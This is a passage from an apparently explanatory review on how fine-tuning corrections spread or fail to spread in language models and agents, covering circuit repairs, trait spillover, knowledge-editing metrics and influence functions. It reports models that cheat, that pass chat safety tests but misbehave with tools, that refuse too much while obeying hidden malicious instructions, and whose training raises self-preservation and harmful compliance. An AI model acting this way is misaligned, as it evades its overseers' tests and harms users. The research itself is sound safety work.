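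Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, works inside the network. The engineer first finds a direction v in the model's activations that represents the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the software removes that direction from each activation h:

h ← h − (h · v)v

Here v has length 1. Training can't reduce the loss by using the removed concept, so it has to fit the examples in another way. Both methods require the engineer to know which trait might spread, and nobody would have thought to inoculate Tülu 3 against the word "elucidate".

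*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that models became misaligned even after researchers filtered the harmful actions out of synthetic training data for agents. The tendency toward misalignment seems to have been spread throughout the remaining data. Repairing the model afterwards looks more promising than filtering. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuning on good answers from a single kind of task reduced misalignment broadly, much as a single refusal restored refusals in general.

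Domingues and colleagues warn that existing remedies reduce emergent misalignment without eliminating it, and that some only hide it. A model may pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains a cue from its training. Inoculation carries this risk because the model learns the bad behaviour as a response to an instruction, so testers should include prompts that resemble that instruction.

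### Repairs that depend on the wording

A correction can also fail on the problem it was meant to fix when that problem is reworded. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for small parts of a network that cause recurring mistakes in arithmetic word problems. They built sets of 100 problems that share one solution method and that a model usually gets wrong. They then used software to search for a small group of units, called a circuit, that they could switch off to correct the mistakes without disturbing answers that were already right. The circuits contained less than 1% of the units searched.

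Next, they rewrote the problems with the same names, numbers and solution, and switched off the original circuit again. For four of the sets, they also searched for a new circuit using the rewritten problems. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Model and type of problem | Original wording, circuit off | Rewritten, no repair | Rewritten, original circuit off | Rewritten, new circuit off |
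|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, misleading premise | 93% | 28% | 42% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B, tracking changes | 91% | 17% | 25% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cumulative target | 95% | 25% | 60% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, percentage risk | 95% | 26% | 92% | 96% |

For Qwen3-8B, most of the repair was specific to the original wording. The mistakes also depended on the wording, since rewriting the misleading-premise problems raised accuracy from 2% to 28% before any repair. Llama's repairs transferred much better, with an average gain of 46 percentage points across five types of problem, compared with 15 for Qwen. The same procedure can therefore produce a narrow correction in one model and a fairly broad one in another.

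The gap between the last two columns overstates the problem somewhat. The software used four fifths of the problems in each set to find the circuit, so the 95% was measured partly on those same problems, whereas the original circuit was tested only on new wording. These tests also switched units off instead of retraining them. When Liu and colleagues retrained a circuit for a mixture of mistakes, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, rose from 80% to 91%. So a repair based on varied mistakes can help with problems that are new to the model.

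Murray and colleagues found that wording can also keep a model from using a skill it already has. When they presented logic questions in the style of the data-extraction exercises Tülu 3 had trained on, the model's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had not trained on those exercises, was barely affected.

### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

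Moving from conversation to action is a bigger change than rewording a prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model that had learned to cheat and gave it standard safety training with chat-style prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to carry out a series of actions. Testing it only in conversation would have missed this misbehavior.

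Other work supports treating the two settings separately. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* compares several fine-tuned models that had worsened by similar amounts on four general safety tests but differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents. The general tests therefore could not have predicted which model was most dangerous with tools. *ClawSafety* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that safety in chat doesn't fully transfer to agents. It predicts that some models will show both failures, refusing too much in conversation while obeying malicious instructions hidden in their working material.

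Chat and agent tests usually differ in their tasks as well as their tools, so a difference in results doesn't prove that the tools are responsible. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which the same model receives the same prompts and safety rules for transferring money, once with working tools and once without. So any difference in behaviour must come from the ability to act.

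Agents can learn to be safe if they are trained in the settings where they act. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools that scores safety and helpfulness separately. Safety training on these tasks greatly improved safety, and 84% of the gain remained after further training for helpfulness. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that more varied safety training worked where training on chat prompts alone had failed.

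### What separates the two failures

A model that has learned the wrong feature can overgeneralize or undergeneralize a correction. Tülu 3, for example, learned to recognize the form of a question instead of whether its claim was true. The correction spreads too far when a harmless case has the learned feature, and not far enough when a relevant case lacks it. Overgeneralization can result when the training data lacks similar cases that need no change, and undergeneralization when the cases that do need one are too alike to show which details are irrelevant.

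Making a correction stronger or weaker mostly trades one failure for the other. With the older methods Stephan and colleagues tested, feedback that strongly changed the answers it applied to also tended to change many others. C3PO weakened this link because its training data included near-scope prompts. Agent developers have started to do something similar. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes AgentAlign, which trains agents on refusals of harmful requests together with harmless tasks that require several tool calls.

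Ten more corrections about opened headphones would probably raise the confidence of the shop's model in its answer without making the rule any clearer. The supervisor would do better to approve a refund for faulty headphones and refuse one for opened earbuds. She should also correct a case in which the model is about to issue the refund itself, because a model that gives the right answer in chat may still send the money.

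## Measuring the reach of a correction

The shop's supervisor can find out whether the support model now refuses refunds on opened headphones by asking it. Finding out how far her correction spread takes more work. An engineer has to compare the model's behaviour in many other cases with what it would have been without the correction, and the result depends on four choices:

| Choice | Delivery robot | Support model |
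|---|---|---|
| Distance from the corrected case | Steps before the ramp, or similarity of features | Similarity in meaning |
| Probe cases | Other wet ramps, dry ramps, wet floors, the turn off the walkway | Opened earbuds, faulty headphones, opening hours |
| Quantity compared | The value of a state, or the action chosen there | The probability of an answer, or the text the model writes |
| Control run | The same training without the takeover | The same fine-tuning without the corrected answer |

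### Distance and probe cases

Time steps are the natural measure of distance for changes that spread through bootstrapping, and feature similarity is the natural measure for changes that spread through shared parameters. The network's gradient kernel is a poor measure because it largely determines where the first update goes. The correction would therefore seem to fade neatly with distance even if it had reached the wrong cases. The measure should come from outside the network, for example from people's judgements of similarity.

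For language models, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measure reach as a curve. If c is the concept that training targeted, the curve at distance x is

R(x) = average of [U(before, c′) − U(after, c′)] over concepts c′ at distance x from c

U is the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about a concept. One study measured U after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. Its test has 352,961 questions at various distances from 584 topics. All eight unlearning methods reduced accuracy most near the target. With one method, ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance grew, while TAR and GradDiff caused large losses at every distance. ELM's curve was nearly the same in four model families, so its shape seems to depend more on the training method than on the model.

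The usual test measures performance on the target and on a broad exam such as MMLU, but on nothing in between. Rinberg and colleagues found that accuracy fell much further on the original hazardous questions than on questions about the most closely related topics. The models had mostly unlearned particular questions rather than the subject.

Rinberg and colleagues measured distance by automatically comparing Wikipedia articles, which can give wrong results. The seven articles closest to "Agent Orange" include a music album, a food dye and the colour orange. When people were asked which of two articles was closer to a topic, they agreed with the software 85% to 97% of the time if one was close and the other distant. If both were distant, agreement fell to chance. Such a measure can separate near cases from far ones but can't rank the far ones.

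*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted links between facts instead. Two facts are linked if they share a person, place or thing. The researchers fine-tuned models on false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France, and calculated the flip rate, which is the share of previously correct answers to other questions that became wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, the flip rate was 93.9% at one link, 79.6% at two and still 74.6% at five. Facts whose answers appear in many other facts were especially vulnerable, so an engineer who tests only obscure facts will probably underestimate the damage.

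A flip rate that hardly falls between two links and five could mean that errors spread far along the links, or that the fine-tuning damaged the model's knowledge in general. Zhang and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5-9B lost 89.9% of the tested facts that shared no person, place or thing with the updates after 100 false updates from the CounterFact dataset, which points towards general damage. They also used 50 unrelated questions to check for a general collapse. A control run on the same neutral training questions, without the false facts, would separate the two explanations more directly.

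### Why two measurements of one correction can disagree

A kernel prediction describes one small update, but training continues after it. Take the linear model from earlier, with features (1, 0) for the wet ramp, (0.8, 0.6) for the loading slope and (0, 1) for the lobby. All values start at 0, and the correction sets the ramp's target to −1. The robot keeps training on the slope, whose target is still 0, and never visits the lobby. The kernel prediction below is scaled so that the ramp makes its full change:

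| State | Kernel prediction | After full training |
|---|---|---|
| Wet ramp | −1 | −1 |
| Loading slope | −0.8 | 0 |
| Lobby | 0 | +1.33 |

To lower the ramp's value without lowering the slope's, training has to raise the second weight to 1.33, and the lobby's value equals that weight. The kernel between the ramp and the lobby is 0, yet the lobby's value changes the most of the three. In a neural network, the kernel also changes during training, and with bootstrapping the targets change too.

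A change in value also doesn't always change behaviour, which changes only when a different option ranks highest. If the support model always gives its most probable answer, raising the probability of "No" from 51% to 95% doesn't change the answer a customer sees, while raising it from 49% to 51% may reverse it. Recording both the probability and the answer shows which cases are close to changing.

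Even two ways of reading a model's text can lead to different verdicts. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed single facts in several models with established editing methods. One method, ROME, rewrites a fact by changing the weights in one layer. They used it on Qwen3.5-9B, then had the model complete sentences about other properties of the same subject. In 67% of cases, the model preferred the inserted answer to the correct one, which looks like severe overgeneralization.

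They then asked the edited model ordinary chat questions that required combining the new fact with another one. Its answers scored 65.8 out of 100 for consistency with the new fact, up from 6.4 before the edit. The model usually worked through the question in steps, which it could not do when completing a sentence. The scores were uneven, with 57% of answers getting full marks and 24% getting none.

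The chat questions tested whether the new fact spread where it should, and the sentences about other properties tested whether it spread where it shouldn't. Both can happen in one model, so the two results are compatible. Ye and colleagues explain that neither outcome follows from the edit itself, because infinitely many models would give the new answer to the edited question and differ everywhere else. The editing method and the original model determine which of these models the engineer gets.

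### Spillover from one trait to others

The most systematic measurement of spread between behaviours comes from Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They chose 24 traits, including sycophancy, risk affinity, cooperation, power-seeking and caring about the user. They strengthened one trait at a time and measured all 24, using four methods:

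- a system prompt that told the model to show the trait
- eight example answers in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- GRPO, with a score for the trait as the reward

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version from before chat training, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Only Qwen3.5-9B was tested with all four methods. The base model had no system-prompt runs, and Nemotron had no runs with examples in the prompt.

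Each trait had at least 100 test questions. Another language model, GPT-5.6-luna, discarded answers that gave no evidence about the trait and scored the rest from 0 to 100. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A→B) = z_B(after strengthening A) − z_B(before)

z_B = (1/σ_B) × average over test questions of log[p / (1 − p)], where p = (score + 0.5) / 101

The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 95 to 99 counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 80. Dividing by σ_B, the standard deviation of these transformed scores for trait B, makes traits comparable. S(A→A) is the on-target change, which shows whether the method worked. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of the 240 main runs because the intended trait had moved by less than 0.2.

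In the median run, the other traits changed by an average of 0.27 times as much as the targeted trait. Larger on-target changes came with more spillover. Because the ratio ignores the direction of each change, random differences between runs can't cancel out, so some of the 0.27 may be noise.

The ratio also averages over very uneven effects. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 on average across the three models. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and lowered caring about the user by 0.52, and an engineer who tested only for cooperation would have missed both changes.

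Hunter and colleagues then tried to predict the spillover from fine-tuning. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the order of predicted and observed changes and equal 1 when the orders match perfectly:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other models on the same trait | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait in the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
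| GRPO for the same trait in the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with the best instructions tried | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | about 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 |

Claude saw the trait definitions and test questions but no results. Its forecasts were less accurate than predictions made by running the experiment on another model or by writing a system prompt, which costs far less than fine-tuning. A developer could use system prompts to decide which traits to test, but a correlation of 0.58 is too low for them to replace the test.

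The low correlation for the reverse effect matters for kernel predictions because the gradient kernel is symmetric, while spillover from fine-tuning mostly was not. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. With GRPO, the correlation for the reverse effect was much higher, at 0.56.

### Drift

The third row of the table predicts spillover without using the trained trait at all. Hunter and colleagues call this common change drift, meaning the change in a trait that occurs whatever trait the training targets. They estimate it for trait B as

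drift(B) = average of S(A′→B) over all trained traits A′ other than B

The average excludes the run being predicted. In Qwen3.5-9B, caring about the user drifted by −0.99, claims of sentience by +0.72 and compliance with harmful requests by +0.56. If fine-tuning this model on a new trait lowers its caring about the user by 1.1, subtracting drift shows that only 0.11 of that drop is specific to the new trait.

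Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on three neutral datasets, meant to teach no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, these runs shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. The pattern of these shifts partly matched the drift, with a correlation of 0.46 across all three models. The neutral runs therefore don't account for all of the drift, perhaps because the trait datasets shared features that the neutral ones lacked.

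Qwen3.5-9B's drift pointed strongly towards its base version (correlation 0.88). One interpretation is that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the character that developers added in chat training. If the shop's model becomes less considerate after the headphones correction, the cause may be fine-tuning in general rather than the refund policy.

It can also matter who wrote the training answers. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers from three other models, without targeting any trait. Training on Qwen3-8B's answers moved Llama's traits clearly towards Qwen3-8B's own (r = 0.90). The effect was weaker for GPT-4.1-mini (0.71) and no better than chance for Nemotron (0.38). A control run should therefore use text by the same author as the correction, in a similar style.

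The study's main limitation is that Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so a large change in one model may be due to chance. Effects that appeared in all three models are better supported. One example is the effect of cooperation on harmful compliance, though part of it may be drift. One model judged all the answers, but a second judge agreed closely on a sample of 1,200 (correlation 0.92). Some traits, such as power-seeking and acquiring resources, are related by definition, so it is not surprising when a change in one spreads to the other.

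### Measures for factual edits

Research on knowledge editing has standard measures for a narrower kind of correction, a change to one fact. Suppose the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14. *ROSE* (2026) defines three scores, each an average over test cases:

- Reliability is the share of edited questions that get the new answer.
- Generality is the share of rewordings that get the new answer, such as "How long do I have to send this back?"
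- Locality is the share of unrelated questions, such as one about opening hours, that get the same answer as before the edit.

Locality measures whether answers stay the same, so a wrong answer that stays wrong counts as a success. None of the three scores covers the consequences of the new fact, such as the return deadline for something bought on 1 March. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects, and often call the ability to apply an edit to them portability. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports portability of only 7% to 28% for every method tested.

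Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, show two editors failing in opposite ways. They made 1,301 edits to Qwen3-8B from the question-answering dataset ZSRE. With ROME, the model gave the new answer to 90% of rewordings (generality), but locality was no higher than 0.20. GRACE, which keeps edits in a separate memory, had perfect locality, but its edits worked on only 1% of rewordings. The average of generality and locality is roughly 0.5 for both, even though ROME's edits spread far too widely and GRACE's hardly spread at all.

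Li and colleagues' own editor, ALOE, learns a gate for each edit that decides when the new fact applies. Locality was at least 0.98 on all three models and three datasets, but generality was only 0.22 to 0.47. They traced this weakness to the gates. In a sample from one edited model, the gates, which range from 0 to 1, opened to an average of 0.86 for the original questions and 0.06 for rewordings. Most rewordings failed because the edit never switched on, not because the model had stored the wrong fact.

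RippleEdits, a benchmark for the consequences of edits, includes both facts that should change and facts that should stay the same. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, scored them separately for five editors on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters:

| Editor | Related facts that changed correctly | Facts to preserve that became wrong |
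|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| Average | 62.5% | 64.7% |

AlphaEdit carried changes to related facts better than ROME but also damaged more of the other facts. GLAME did best on both measures, so reducing one error doesn't always increase the other. Huang and colleagues' own method, JNO, plans the wanted changes and the protection of other facts together. On the newer LLaMA3-8B, it scored 72.1 for logical consequences and 72.4 for preserving the subject's other properties, compared with 63.1 and 58.7 for the best existing methods. JNO rejects about 4% of requested edits because it predicts they will go badly, and its scores include those requests.

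Scores that leave out failed edits can mislead, because an editor that succeeds only on the easiest edits could score higher than one that succeeds on nearly all of them. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) follows the original RippleEdits procedure, which measures consequences only for successful edits. Between 18 and 99 of 100 edits qualified, depending on the condition, so the paper warns against comparing the scores directly.

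The choice of denominator also affects measures of damage. Suppose an edit should leave ten facts alone, the model knew six of them beforehand, and the edit destroys three of those six. Huang and colleagues' rate would be 30%, because it divides by all ten. Zhang and colleagues' flip rate would be 50%, because it divides by the six the model knew.

### Estimating the effect of one example

Retraining a model without each correction in turn would show what every correction did, but it would cost one training run per correction. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the influence of a training example z on a test case z′ as

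I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss on an example. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as the parameters move in each direction from their trained values. The simplest approximation replaces H with the identity matrix, which leaves the inner product of two gradients and ignores the other data.

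In the robot example, if H is the identity matrix, the estimated changes are −1 for the ramp, −0.8 for the slope and 0 for the lobby, the same as the kernel prediction. With the correct H, calculated from training on the ramp and the slope, the estimates are −1 for the ramp, 0 for the slope and +1.33 for the lobby, which exactly match the changes after full training.

This works perfectly because the example is linear with a squared error. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that influence functions approximate retraining when the loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, and the model is at its minimum. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, so influence functions instead estimate roughly how the model would respond to a change in one example's weight while staying close to its current parameters and outputs.

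Retraining is an unreliable standard, because random differences between runs can outweigh the effect of one example. Removing examples one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If ten corrections about headphones support the same answer, removing any one may change nothing, even though removing all ten would restore the old answer.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on small language models. They trained the models with and without all the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact to find out which sentences had taught it, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact, and the results varied with the setting and the approximation used.

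*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) explains that an influence score predicts the effect of a tiny change in a training example's weight. A correction that changes the example's answer from "Yes" to "No" changes what the example teaches, so the old example's score doesn't predict the result. An engineer can still use influence scores to search thousands of prompts for likely side effects, then train the model to measure the effects on those prompts.

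### A protocol for comparing observed and intended reach

The following protocol is a synthesis of the methods above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Before training, the person who made the correction, or several people who know the policy, choose probe cases and set a target reach for each. The target is how much the correction should change the model's behaviour in that case. If the person's intention is uncertain, the target can be an average over the possible readings, as under the Bayesian standard.
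2. The engineer adds cases that people might not think of, including rewordings, tasks with tools, randomly chosen prompts and cases that influence scores or system-prompt tests flag as risky.
3. The engineer trains one set of models with the correction and a control set without it. The control set gets the same amount of neutral text by the same author, and each set includes several runs.
4. The observed reach in each case is the average result with the correction minus the average result in the control set.
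5. The engineer reports excess and shortfall separately, for every case as well as on average.

If t is the target and o the observed reach, and a positive number means a change in the intended direction, then

shortfall = max(0, t − o) and excess = max(0, o − t)

Where the target is 0, a change in either direction counts as excess.

Suppose the supervisor has corrected the model's answer about opened headphones, and the engineer measures how often it refuses a refund. All the numbers in this table are invented. The first two columns of figures are refusal rates, and the others are percentage points:

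| Probe case | Control | Corrected | Observed reach | Target reach | Shortfall | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened headphones, reworded | 30% | 90% | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Opened earbuds | 30% | 70% | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Opened headphones, model can issue the refund | 20% | 30% | 10 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Faulty headphones | 10% | 60% | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Faulty kettle | 10% | 30% | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
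| Average | 20% | 56% | 36 | 36 | 14 | 14 |

The model still pays out most refunds on opened headphones when it has the tool, and it turns away most customers whose headphones are faulty. The average reach still exactly equals the average target, because the 14 points of shortfall and 14 points of excess cancel. A report with only those two averages would therefore make the correction look perfect. Halving every observed change would reduce the average excess to 7 points but raise the average shortfall to 25.

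Including the control run also changes the result. Suppose the original model refused refunds on faulty headphones 5% of the time. A before-and-after comparison would show a rise of 55 points, but 5 of those points also appeared in the control run and shouldn't be attributed to the correction.

Noise inflates both errors, because shortfall and excess can never be negative. With 100 answers per case from each model, the difference between two refusal rates has a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points from sampling alone, and differences between training runs add to that. Comparing control runs with one another shows how much excess appears without any correction. The engineer should treat an excess of that size as noise until more runs confirm that it is real.

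The cases also differ in importance. Refusing a refund for faulty goods may break the law, while wrongly accepting opened earbuds costs the shop one sale. The supervisor can give each case a weight before training, but shortfall and excess should still stay separate, because a single weighted total could hide the same errors again.
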